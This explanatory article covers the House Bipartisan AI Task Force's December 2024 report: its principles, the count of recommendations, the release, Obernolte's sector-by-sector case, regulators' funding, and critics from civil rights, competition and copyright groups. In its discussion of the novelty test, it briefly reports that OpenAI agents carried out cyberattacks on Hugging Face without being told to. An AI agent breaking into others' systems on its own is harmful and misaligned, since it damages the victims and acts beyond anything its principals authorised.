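# The release and reception of the House AI task force report of December 2024

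## The task force, its report and the release on 17 December 2024

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, made up of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats in the US House of Representatives, spent most of 2024 working out how Congress should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). It published its conclusions on 17 December 2024 in a report of more than 250 pages. The task force mainly advised Congress to legislate in small steps and leave AI to the regulators that already oversee each field, such as medicine or banking, rather than create a new AI agency or pass a single comprehensive AI law. Some readers thought this sensible, while others thought it far too little. The task force left questions about state AI laws and the risks of the most advanced systems mostly unanswered, and both were still before Congress in 2026.

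### Who sat on it and how it worked

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of its Democratic minority, set up the task force on 20 February 2024. Its members were to explore how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI and to consider what safety rules, or "guardrails", the country might need (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). The two leaders asked for a report with guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals". The joint press release for the finished report in December, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, mentions the principles and recommendations but not the policy proposals.

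Johnson and Jeffries each picked twelve members. The chair, Republican Jay Obernolte, and the co-chair, Democrat Ted Lieu, both knew the subject well by the standards of Congress. Obernolte holds a master's degree in artificial intelligence and had run a video game company. Lieu called himself "a recovering Computer Science major" in the February announcement. Both represented districts in California, as did five other members. The group was about as politically broad as the House itself. It included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, from the left of the Democratic party, and Eric Burlison and Michael Cloud of the House Freedom Caucus, the hard-line conservative bloc. All 24 members who started in February were still listed in December.

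The task force could not send bills to the House floor, which is the job of the standing committees. Its 24 members came from 20 of those committees, so most committees with some responsibility for AI were represented. By Obernolte's count, the task force met 25 times, often behind closed doors. The members spoke with more than 100 technical experts, officials, academics, legal scholars and business leaders, according to The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*. Closed sessions leave no public transcript, so outsiders can judge the advice the members received only by how they used it.

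A bipartisan Senate working group under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had published its own AI roadmap in May 2024. CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*, a notice from the Computing Research Association to its members, described the roadmap and the House report as similar but noted a difference on funding. The senators had asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research, while the House members supported research funding without naming a sum.

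### Seven principles and fifteen chapters

The task force put seven principles at the front of its report to frame everything that follows:

- **Identify AI issue novelty.** Ask whether AI has created a new problem or whether an old one, perhaps already covered by law, has turned up in a new form.
- **Promote AI innovation.**
- **Protect against AI risks and harms.** Match the rules to the size of the risk, without choking off innovation.
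- **Empower government with AI.** Equip federal agencies to use the technology themselves.
- **Affirm the use of a sectoral regulatory structure.** Under sectoral regulation each field's own regulator deals with AI in that field, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.
- **Take an incremental approach.** Legislate in small steps and revise them as the technology changes.
- **Keep humans at the center of AI policy.** This covers both the values that people build into AI systems and the supply of skilled workers.

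Most of these principles are about how to legislate, with little on what to enact. Those on novelty, sectors and small steps all call for patience. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, saw the central theme as the idea that the federal government should enforce existing laws before writing new ones.

Fifteen chapters apply the principles to particular areas. Each contains key findings on the current situation and recommendations for Congress or the agencies. The chapters cover the government's own use of AI (10 recommendations), federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law (1), data privacy (2), national security (4), research, development and standards (12), civil rights and civil liberties (5), education and the workforce (12), intellectual property (2), content authenticity, including deepfakes (6), open and closed AI systems (4), energy use and data centers (6),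 small business (5), agriculture (5), health care (5) and financial services (6).

The report makes a combined 24 recommendations on research and education, where hardly anyone in Congress objects to doing more, but only one on federal preemption of state law, perhaps the most contentious topic it covers.

The task force often asks Congress to look into an issue. On synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated, it wrote that Congress "should examine legislation that helps create or identify the legal responsibilities" of developers, producers and distributors. Members could support that wording even if they disagreed about what the responsibilities should be. The task force also urged Congress to clarify copyright law, after noting that it was unclear whether legislation was needed. It also discussed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool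 of computing power and data for researchers that then existed only as a pilot. Axios, which saw the report before other outlets, quoted the advice that the pilot "should be monitored in preparation for a possible full-scale NAIRR".

A few recommendations are stronger. One would require federal agencies to give people "plain language notification and appeals processes" when AI has substantially shaped a decision about them, according to FedScoop's *House AI task force releases final report*. In its commentary *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI*, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, interprets another as a call for data centers to pay for any new energy infrastructure they need.

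The report's closing pages also list subjects that the members had not fully explored, including export controls, election integrity, law enforcement and transportation. Elkind (2024) drew attention to this list in *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*.

### Conflicting counts

Published counts of the report's recommendations differ, partly because the task force itself gave two figures. The members count 89 in the introduction, but the two chairs count 85 in their covering letter. The report's overview list supports the chairs' count, since its chapter figures, given above, add up to 85. The same list has 66 key findings.

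CRA and MeriTalk repeated the total of 89. *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), gives 85, as does *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*, which the law firm Steptoe wrote for its clients. The higher figure may be left over from an earlier draft, though that is a guess. The better figure is 85, because readers can check it against the list. The Hill and MeriTalk also reported 14 policy areas, but there are 15.

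Sources disagree on the report's page count. The Office of Yvette Clarke (2024), a Democratic member of the task force, gave 253 pages on the day of release, as did The Hill. On the same day Don Beyer, another Democratic member, welcomed a 273-page report in a statement carried by Barnabi in *House Task Force on AI releases 273-page report of policy recommendations*. MeriTalk also gave 273, as did *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) two months later. Elkind described the report as both "253-page" and "nearly 300-page" in one article.

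Two members' own offices disagreed on the page count, so careless reporting cannot be the whole explanation. Most likely, people were counting different things. The figures differ by exactly twenty pages, which is about what one would expect if some people used the number printed on the last page and others used the length of the electronic file, including its cover, letter and contents. Nothing suggests that the two figures belong to versions with different recommendations.

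### The day of the release

The task force released its report on Tuesday, 17 December 2024, near the end of the session. It gave the report first to Axios, whose summary quoted Johnson, Obernolte and Lieu in the words of the joint press release, so the summary and the press release must have come out close together. Other outlets followed quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) has a time stamp equivalent to 10:30 a.m. in Washington.

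The four official statements are all polite, but the people who made them differed in what they expected to happen next. Johnson said that Congress now had "a better understanding" of the technology and did not mention legislation. In February he had spoken of AI transforming "our economy and our society", but in December he changed this to "our economy and national security" in an otherwise very similar sentence. Jeffries called the report "serious, sober and substantive" and said he hoped it would inform legislation. The week before, he had told reporters that he wanted AI measures in the stopgap spending bill that Congress had to pass to avoid a government shutdown.

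Obernolte presented the report as a roadmap for protecting consumers while sustaining investment in AI. Lieu, the most modest of the four, said the members had done their best with the information they had, but "we don't know what we don't know". He said the report was only a first step.

At the press conference that followed, reporters mostly recorded Obernolte's case for relying on existing regulators rather than creating a new AI bureaucracy. He also said those regulators would need support. In a second story that day, Axios contrasted this with the stopgap bill, which would leave key technology agencies short of money. Obernolte answered that resources included money, but that many departments already had what they needed.

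Accounts of the event also mention remarks by three other members. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, talked about his long effort to get visas for international students in science and engineering. He said the idea had "overwhelming bipartisan support" but failed every year, partly because of disputes over which committee had jurisdiction. According to NetChoice, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and a doctor, described health care as one of the first and best uses of AI, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, spoke about AI's role in reducing poverty and improving equity in poorer countries.

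Foster also argued that day for a secure digital identity, a government-backed way for people to prove who they are online. In *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, by the Washington news site NOTUS, he put fraud against COVID relief programs at between $60 billion and $120 billion, much of it identity fraud, and said that countries with such a system had not suffered the same losses. NOTUS did not specify whether he said this from the podium. It described the report as recommending a national identity verification system, which looks too strong. According to MeriTalk, the task force only suggested digital identity technology as one possible way to counter fraud and fakes.

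The same caution applies to other members in the day's coverage. NOTUS quoted Ami Bera, a California Democrat, who wanted the task force to continue or become a formal select committee, and cited Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, on AI as a tool for cybersecurity. It did not report where either of them spoke. Clarke, like Beyer, issued a written statement. She was pleased with the findings and glad that they covered civil rights, but said the report was "not a complete summation" of what she wanted from AI legislation.

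Obernolte was due to meet that afternoon with Johnson and David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom President-elect Donald Trump had chosen as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The task force had met Trump's technology transition team the week before. Obernolte told reporters that they had discussed what to do with President Biden's executive order on AI, which items needed legislation, and how the White House and Congress could coordinate their efforts. Discussions with Johnson about whether the task force would continue in the next Congress were still under way.

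### Why the report names almost no bills

By The Hill's count, lawmakers had introduced more than 100 AI bills during that Congress, and most had stalled. Foster told FedScoop that earlier drafts of the report did more to single out individual bills, and that the final version mostly flagged issues Congress might want to take up.

According to Axios, the task force avoided naming bills because members started to disagree about their wording, and naming them became counterproductive. Bias is the clearest example. Nearly everyone on the task force agreed that biased AI systems do harm and that someone should reduce it, but they did not agree on details such as those in Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies report assessments of bias to the Federal Trade Commission.

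But partisan disagreement can't explain every omission. Obernolte and Lieu left out their own AI Grand Challenges Act, which would offer prizes for solving problems in fields such as health and national security, and a bill on reporting AI security incidents that Obernolte had sponsored with Deborah Ross, a Democrat. The omissions look more like the result of a general rule than of individual vetoes. Such a rule would appeal to two chairs trying to get 24 signatures, because nobody would have to explain to a member why a colleague's bill was in and theirs was not.

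The exception was the CREATE AI Act, which the task force mentioned by name and which would give NAIRR a permanent basis in law. Even so, the task force advised only monitoring the NAIRR pilot with a possible expansion in mind.

With the bills gone, the task force adopted its recommendations unanimously, NOTUS reported. That was an achievement for a group that included both Ocasio-Cortez and the Freedom Caucus. Unanimity on a bill would have been more impressive, because members who agree that Congress should "explore" transparency have not yet agreed on who must disclose what. Obernolte acknowledged this, saying that the task force did not think everyone had to agree on every aspect of AI immediately and that it had "some runway" to work through the differences.

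Republicans also had little reason to make deals on AI in December, because a new Congress would convene within three weeks and Trump would take office on 20 January, giving them control of both chambers and the White House. At least two of the task force's 24 members would not be in the new Congress to follow up. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, was retiring, and Michelle Steel, a California Republican, had lost her seat in November. Obernolte told reporters that the report would have an effect only if future Congresses put some of its recommendations into law.

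## The case for regulating in small steps, sector by sector

Obernolte made most of the public case for the task force's approach, in speeches and interviews that began before the release and continued into 2026. Lieu agreed with him about the method but talked more about the dangers. Both argued for strengthening existing regulators because no one knows much about where AI is heading.

### Why not one big bill

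At the press conference, Obernolte called it "foolish to assume we know enough about AI" to regulate it all with a single large law, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility*. At an event sponsored by Amazon's cloud computing business on 4 December, he had similarly said he wanted Congress to break the subject into "bite-sized pieces", according to Nextgov's *Forthcoming House AI report will call for incremental regulation*. The task force called this principle incrementalism.

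Obernolte, a Republican, wanted to avoid the approach of the European Union's AI Act, a single law covering AI across the whole economy, which entered into force in August 2024. He was still criticizing Europe's approach in March 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Policymakers weigh in on the future of US AI regulation* (2025). Beyer, a Democrat, also thought the European approach too bureaucratic, according to *Road to Responsible AI*, which the Washington radio station WTOP based on a November 2024 interview with Obernolte.

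Bera, who is a doctor, gave a good example of how an AI law could become outdated. He spoke alongside Obernolte in February 2025 at an event described in The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force*. He said a medical algorithm approved today "could be totally different a year from now", and one that a big health system has tested on patients in San Francisco might not work the same way in a small rural hospital in Alabama. If Congress wrote detailed testing rules for such software into a statute, it would have to keep amending them, while an agency can usually revise its guidance faster.

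Obernolte also worried that mistakes in regulation would hurt small companies most. Apple and Google have plenty of lawyers to deal with complicated rules, he told WTOP, but "two guys trying to start the next Google in a garage" do not. If Congress gets a law wrong, the damage is also limited to one field when the law is narrow rather than comprehensive.

Obernolte later moved beyond small bills. In June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

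### Existing regulators and different uses

Regulating in small steps would look reckless if no law applied to AI in the meantime. Obernolte said at the press conference that AI was "already largely regulated" in the United States and that people who feared otherwise were wrong. He usually cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which by November 2024 had processed more than a thousand applications involving AI in medical devices, the riskiest use of AI he could think of.

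The FDA is an unusually favorable example, though. It has specialists who review many medical devices before companies may sell them. Few other regulators have this power. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants, for instance, does not need a federal agency's approval first. The FDA's record is good evidence that a strong regulator can handle AI in its own field, but much weaker evidence about fields where the regulator has less power or does not exist.

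Another argument for regulating by sector is that risk depends on use. Obernolte's favorite example, which he refined over time, was an AI model that would be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker but harmless in a video game. "Same model, two different deployments, completely different risk profiles," he said in early 2026, as MeriTalk reported. A rule attached to the model would be too strict for the game or too lax for the pacemaker, so it makes sense to leave decisions about pacemakers to people who understand them. The comparison works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which can give medical advice and write game code for the same person.

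If what matters is how AI is used, the law should address the results. Obernolte argued that Congress doesn't need to define AI exactly if it concentrates on harmful effects. That helps because any law about "AI" has to specify which software counts, and a definition broad enough for chatbots may also cover credit-scoring programs that banks have used for decades. A law against discrimination in lending avoids this problem, because lenders who reject applicants for their race break it whether they use a spreadsheet or a neural network.

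Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, considers this focus on outcomes the most important principle in AI regulation. On a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI’s Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), he argued that legislators who try to control what happens inside an AI system may not be able to tell in advance where the harm lies.

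But rules about outcomes are also hard to write, as Obernolte admitted. Almost everyone agrees that faked images of politicians should not deceive voters. He gave WTOP the example of an opponent publishing an AI-generated picture of Darth Vader with an arm around Obernolte. The opponent would call it parody, and free speech law might well protect it. Obernolte thought the main question was whether a reasonable person would believe the picture was real.

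### Working through the novelty test

In practice, the task force's principle on issue novelty sorts problems into those AI has created, those it has changed and those it has left largely unchanged.

Sexual deepfakes are Thierer's example of a new problem. At an event in early 2025, MeriTalk reported, Obernolte described students using apps to put a classmate's face on a pornographic body, and doubted that any high school had avoided the problem. A convincing fake once took skill and time, and laws written for real photographs may not cover fabricated ones. The test therefore supports a new but narrow law.

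Thierer estimated that the FDA had been dealing with computerized medicine for 15 to 20 years. AI adds the difficulty that Bera raised, software that keeps developing after the regulator has approved it. Under a sector-by-sector approach, Congress would leave the FDA in charge and ask whether it has the authority and staff to check products again later. Thierer grouped driverless cars with medical software, because the computing is new but regulators have dealt with cars for a century.

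Cyber theft is one old problem that may need no new law. Stealing data is illegal whatever tools the thief uses, so NetChoice concluded in January 2025 that police and regulators needed resources to adapt, and that Congress did not need to pass another law against it.

That example has become less convincing. In September 2026 Obernolte and Lieu joined eight other members in asking House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They did so after OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, launched cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Breaking into computers is still a crime, but laws against it depend heavily on what a person knew or intended, and it is less obvious whom to charge if an agent breaks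 in without anyone telling it to. The novelty test still seems a sensible way to sort problems, as long as legislators apply it again when the facts change.

### How the chairs differed

Lieu had said at the launch of the task force that the work would not be an "easy or quick or one-time task", according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson. He was in effect describing an incremental approach, though he did not call it that. But he and Obernolte drew somewhat different lessons from their shared ignorance.

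Obernolte saw ignorance about AI mainly as a reason not to legislate broadly. He blamed science fiction for many public fears and preferred to talk about disinformation, fraud, data privacy and national security. Lieu described AI as "simultaneously amazing and alarming" on a podcast summarized in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *California lawmaker Ted Lieu discusses AI regulation and legislative efforts* (2025). He said that nobody really knows how large language models work and that they sometimes give fluent answers that are completely false. For that reason, he wanted firm limits where mistakes would be intolerable. He thought software that fills prescriptions has to be right every time, and in 2023 he introduced a bill that would stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own.

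Thierer was pleased that the task force had found limited evidence for restricting open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Lieu was more guarded about them than the report. He supported open models, especially for academic and government research, but warned that the risks would need careful management as the models became more advanced.

The two chairs' positions were closer in practice than they sounded. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is a short rule about one use of the technology, so it fits easily into Obernolte's approach.

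### Why supporters agreed

Several business groups welcomed the report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which lobbies for American companies, said on the day of release that the findings and recommendations closely matched its call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". It also looked forward to working on the recommendations, "including the implementation of a preemptive national privacy law", which would override state privacy laws. The Chamber seems to have read its own wishes into the report on privacy, since NetChoice, which also follows the issue closely, found that the task force did not recommend how to balance federal and state privacy law.

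NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, was particularly glad that the task force had rejected a new AI agency. Its members would have been among the agency's first targets, but its argument is still a serious one. NetChoice argued that the government can more easily teach the FDA about AI than build an agency that understands both AI and every field in which people use it. An AI agency would need its own experts on pacemakers, mortgages and crop management, or would have to borrow them from the regulators it was meant to improve on.

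*Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), a collection of fifteen responses, includes two supporters from think tanks. Daniel Castro is a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which gets some of its funding from technology companies. He praised the report for setting out clearly what to regulate, who should do it and how. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, liked the report's optimism and its preference for addressing demonstrable harms over speculative ones. He also approved of its support for industry-developed standards for testing AI systems, because he thought current tests often relied on "vibes".

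Castro's praise for the report's clarity is hard to reconcile with its many recommendations that Congress examine or explore something. Thierer, who liked the report as much, told Lawfare that it contained a lot of ambiguous language and avoided some of the hardest questions. The supporters were all relieved that the task force had declined to propose a licensing system or a new agency, even if they disagreed about how much substance the report had.

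Thierer was the most open about this. He compared the report with a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023, where OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was one of the witnesses. By his account, participants compared AI to the atom bomb, and one senator suggested starting from the premise that AI wants to kill us. They also discussed possible global controls and a new body to license AI systems, something like an "FDA for algorithms". Nineteen months later, Thierer found the task force's tone balanced and sober, and he counted more than 20 uses of "flexible" or "flexibility" in its report. He thought tone mattered because entrepreneurs and investors take signals from the way politicians talk. Thierer scorned the idea of an FDA for algorithms, although Obernolte's best example was the FDA itself.

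Thierer had testified to the task force in favor of overriding state AI laws, and his main complaint was that it did not take up the idea. On the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, he supported the gradual approach with figures from the internet era. The United States regulated lightly in the 1990s while Europe passed broad rules, and by his count 19 of the world's 25 most valuable digital companies are now American and only one is European. He called this a natural experiment. The comparison is suggestive, but the United States also had far more venture capital and a large market with one main language, so the figures can't show how much of the gap is due to regulation.

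### Money and testing

At the event on 4 December, Obernolte said sectoral regulation "will only work if we empower those sectoral regulators" with resources and tools. His case therefore depends on funding decisions that the task force had no power to make.

Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) raised the problem of resources for regulators on the day of the release, in light of the stopgap spending bill. Obernolte answered that many departments already had enough. He also said the coming Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting project, need not conflict with supporting regulators, since AI could help agencies streamline their work. By February 2025 he was less cheerful about the budget, telling Axios that he would have to avoid four-letter words to describe the appropriations process. He still defended DOGE and expected most of what it cut to prove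 wasteful.

The AI Safety Institute, the federal body for AI testing and standards, was to supply the tools. Obernolte called his plan "hub and spoke". The institute, presumably the hub, would develop ways of measuring what AI systems do and how they fail. Each regulator could then adapt them, so that the FDA and a banking regulator would not both have to invent a test for false answers. Obernolte wanted to protect the institute from the incoming administration, and Lieu wanted Congress to fund it by law. Lieu told Axios in February 2025 that if Congress did that, the executive branch would have to carry it out.

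The institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with very little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" for all the center would have to do. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman also supported an increase but did not want the dispute to endanger the bill. Even the $100 million would only have been an authorization, which permits spending but does not provide the money.

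The funding problem has proved a serious weakness in the case for sectoral regulation. It undercuts Obernolte's early assurance that many departments had what they needed, since eighteen months later he was asking for ten times the current budget of the one office meant to help all of them. A new agency might not have been better, though, because Congress would have had to pay for that too.

### The missing select committee

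Regulating in small steps also requires someone in Congress to take the next one. In January 2025 Obernolte described the report as "a giant to-do list for future Congresses", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025). But the task force had finished its work, so nobody was clearly responsible for acting on the list.

Obernolte wanted the House to turn the task force into a select committee, a special committee on one subject. Bera backed him at the Ripon Society event and said members of both parties were still pushing for it. Because nearly every policy committee has a claim on some part of AI, Obernolte thought they needed a "nucleus" to get bills started. He was happy for the bills to go to the usual committees afterwards, but in February 2025 he said those committees suspected him of trying to take their jurisdiction. He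 told FedScoop that he would settle for a working group or another task force (*California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*).

He does not appear to have got any of them. In December 2025 House Democrats set up their own commission on AI and the economy, with Lieu as a co-chair and "key roles" for Democrats who had served on the task force, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, complained that Republicans were "largely MIA" on AI policy. The commission could study the subject, but it was a minority-party group and could not replace the bipartisan body that Obernolte and Bera had wanted.

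Progress on the to-do list has been slow even where members agree. Early in 2025 Obernolte named the CREATE AI Act, which would make the shared research resource NAIRR permanent, as an obvious first target. He tried to reassure colleagues about the cost by saying that companies would donate most of the computing power and data. Committees in both chambers had already approved a version in the previous Congress. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a NAIRR bill 29 to 0, bringing it back to roughly the stage it had reached two years earlier.

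The letter of September 2026 suggests that this was typical. Its ten signers wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, and they asked House leaders to move them forward. Obernolte, who had spoken of having "some runway" in December 2024, joined the others in warning that Congress should act "before true catastrophes occur". Late in 2026 a special committee was still only a proposal. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed one this time for both chambers.

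## The case that the report asked for too little

Within three days of the release, several civil rights, consumer and competition advocates complained that the task force asked Congress for too little. Iyer and Hendrix published the advocates' statements alongside those from think tanks that liked the report. Few critics rejected it outright. Most praised the members for describing how AI can harm people, but objected that they proposed hardly anything in response.

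### Harms without remedies

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, said the report was "gesturing towards" the harms of rapid AI adoption while offering few meaningful policies to deal with them. She was glad it covered bias, discrimination and the displacement of workers, but thought it heavily favored faster adoption, even in fields where the benefits of large AI systems are unproven.

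Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, had spoken to the task force and thanked Jeffries and Lieu for making sure that it considered civil rights. But she described faulty AI systems that deny people life-saving care, reject mortgages for deserving families and put people in jail for crimes they did not commit. She wanted regular testing of such systems and a ban on biased AI, and listed these among the report's "notable gaps".

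The chapter on civil rights and civil liberties has two key findings and five recommendations. Kudrin and colleagues summarize the recommendations roughly as follows:

- Developers should keep humans involved in significant decisions.
- Agencies must understand how AI comes to discriminate, and guard against it.
- Regulators in each field need the resources and expertise to reduce AI risks there.
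- AI systems should be transparent to the people they affect.
- AI producers should develop standards to reduce biased decisions.

Wiley was right about the gaps: an employer that bought biased hiring software would face no new duty to test it. The summary makes the chapter sound firmer than it is, since according to Axios the task force asked Congress only to "explore" transparency for people affected by AI decisions.

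Alex Ault of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law complained that people are "kept in the dark" about how and when AI shapes their lives. The task force asked for more when the government itself was using AI. It wanted federal agencies to notify people, offer an appeal, and disclose their data, their software and how they develop and use their models. An agency that could not publish its data for privacy or security reasons would still have to explain how it collected them. These measures would not apply to someone screened out by a private employer's software.

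The members answered that they agreed someone should reduce bias but disagreed about how. Some of that disagreement was political, but the problem is also hard. A lender might try to approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or try to be wrong equally often about each, but it usually cannot do both if the groups repay their loans at different rates. A ban on biased AI would have to specify which kind of bias it covered. That is a good reason to draft carefully, but it does not explain why the task force did not recommend that companies at least measure bias and report what they find.

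Privacy is probably where the report's recommendations fall furthest short of the harms it describes. The task force described AI developers collecting data from websites in breach of the sites' terms, and cited allegations that Google had trained AI on its customers' Gmail messages and documents. It then made two short recommendations, to promote access to data "in privacy-enhanced ways" and to pursue privacy laws that are "generally applicable and technology-neutral". A member of Congress could follow both and still not know whether to forbid what Google allegedly did.

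Brennan's charge that the report favored adoption is harder to judge. Only 7 of the 85 recommendations cover civil rights and privacy, but that count is a crude measure because some of the research recommendations also concern ways of testing AI. Brennan disliked the prominence of energy and national security, but the task force also discussed carbon emissions and strain on power grids, and it wanted Congress to oversee military AI. The task force predicted that AI would mostly help workers rather than replace them, and it concentrated on training, which will not be enough if that prediction is wrong.

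Brennan's better evidence came from outside the report and suggested that Washington could move quickly on AI when the aim was to build or buy more of it. That same week, Congress passed the annual defense bill with provisions to speed up the military's adoption of AI. She also pointed to news that President Biden was considering an order to build data centers faster, which she feared would let them exceed pollution limits. Biden signed an order on data centers on 14 January 2025, although Kudrin and colleagues describe it as prioritizing clean energy.

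### Safeguards before release

Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, criticized the task force's approach as "ex-post", meaning that regulators act after harms appear instead of requiring tests or safeguards before a company releases a product. She wanted Congress to require transparency and "safety-by-design", under which developers address likely dangers while building a product. Otherwise, she argued, serious and preventable harms would continue.

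Fazlullah cited social media as a precedent. Congress held back when the first big networks appeared more than 20 years ago, and in her view users are still suffering the results. The comparison has some force, but few people at the time could have said what a good law on social networks should contain. Fazlullah accepted that no single law could cover all of AI's unseen consequences, which is close to what Obernolte thought. But she concluded that Congress should set minimum protections now and keep revising them, while he preferred to wait for evidence in each field.

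Willmary Escoto, policy counsel at the digital rights group Access Now, made a more specific proposal, that companies carry out algorithmic impact assessments before they put a system into use. In a typical assessment, a company records what the system will decide, whom it could harm and how it has been tested. Requiring these assessments would partly answer Obernolte's argument that Congress knows too little to regulate broadly. Congress would not have to predict what will go wrong with a hiring program, because it could require the company that sells or uses the program to look for problems. Escoto otherwise found the report promising, though she was still reading it when she commented.

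Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization, gave perhaps the best reason for examining AI systems before they cause harm, though she did not present it as one. She said that AI systems can develop "unexpected, and even arbitrary, preferences" as well as repeat historical discrimination. Ex post regulation works only if someone notices the harm. If hiring software learns to mark people down for their résumé layout, the rejected applicants will probably never find out, so they can't complain. Even if they do find out, discrimination law may not help them if the quirk has nothing to do with race, sex or another protected trait.

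Fazlullah's label fits only part of the report. The task force wanted to strengthen regulators such as the FDA, which already reviews products before release. A person who checks an important decision can also catch a mistake before it hurts anyone. Her criticism applies best to products that no regulator reviews in advance, such as most hiring software and general-purpose chatbots.

Assessments also cost money. The task force expected federal compliance rules to burden small businesses most and recommended easing that burden. Congress could require assessments only for decisions about jobs, housing, credit and health care. It could instead exempt the smallest companies, but a small vendor's hiring software can reject as many people as a large vendor's if enough employers buy it. Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act, which the task force did not name, had already proposed something similar.

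### Competition and copyright

Courtney Radsch directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. She argued that a few companies already dominate AI's supply of chips, computing power, data and talent, and that their dominance threatens innovation and national security. The task force wanted to protect both, so she was surprised to find antitrust only in an appendix.

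She was right that it is in the appendix, which is called "Areas for Future Exploration". The appendix also covers election integrity, which Wiley had raised when she asked for specific measures against AI-generated disinformation aimed at voters. The members at least acknowledged what they had left undone. They also touched on competition in the chapter on small business, noting that high start-up costs make it hard for small AI firms to compete with large ones and that open models can reduce those costs. But they recommended AI literacy, lighter compliance burdens and a closer look at small firms' lack of resources, none of which would reduce a large company's control over chips or data.

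Radsch's colleague Claire Kelloway found the same omission in the chapter on agriculture. A company that sells seed and chemicals may also sell the AI software that advises farmers on what to plant and spray. Kelloway argued that such a company has a financial reason to recommend its own products, and that the largest agribusinesses control the data needed to build a rival program. She wanted the Department of Agriculture to promote open access to farm data. Kelloway was worried about the advice farmers would get from AI, whereas the task force, according to Kudrin and colleagues, saw the main obstacles to adopting it on farms as high costs, lack of technical knowledge and poor internet connections.

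Radsch was angriest about copyright. AI developers train their models on huge amounts of text and images, often without asking or paying the people who made them, and many of those people have sued. The main legal question is whether this is "fair use", an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. With so many cases pending, the task force declined to recommend legislation on it. The intellectual property chapter has only two recommendations, which are to clarify how the law applies to AI and to counter deepfakes, for example by letting people protect rights in their own identity.

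There was a reasonable case for waiting, since the courts might settle the question under existing law, but Radsch thought that waiting would favor the developers, who would spend those years building "an entire new industry based on theft". She cited a Senate hearing on AI and journalism earlier in 2024, where she saw agreement between the parties that training on publishers' work without permission or payment was not fair use. She also noticed that the task force acknowledged the effort AI companies put into preparing specialized training data, but not the effort of gathering news or writing a book. By her account, the report does not mention journalism.

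Radsch passed over one point in the report that favors creators. According to Kudrin and colleagues, one of whom works on government policy at Google, the task force recognized how hard it is for creators to learn whether and how developers are using their work. Requiring developers to disclose their training data would be an obvious remedy, but by Radsch's account the task force repeated the companies' argument that dealing with intellectual property in that data "could be extremely challenging to do at scale". She replied that working out calorie counts was not easy either, and food producers still have to do it. Her analogy somewhat understates the difficulty, because a food company knows its ingredients, while a developer may not know who owns each of several billion web pages. Still, listing the sources would be much easier than tracing every owner.

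### Critics who also approved

Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser to Biden, said that Congress had "mostly failed to act on AI governance" and should have done much more in 2024 to turn agreement into law. She wanted the next Congress to legislate. She did welcome the task force's search for common ground on privacy, worker protections and discrimination, its attention to deepfakes and cloned voices, and its view that everyone from the developer of a system to the organization that uses it shares responsibility for the results.

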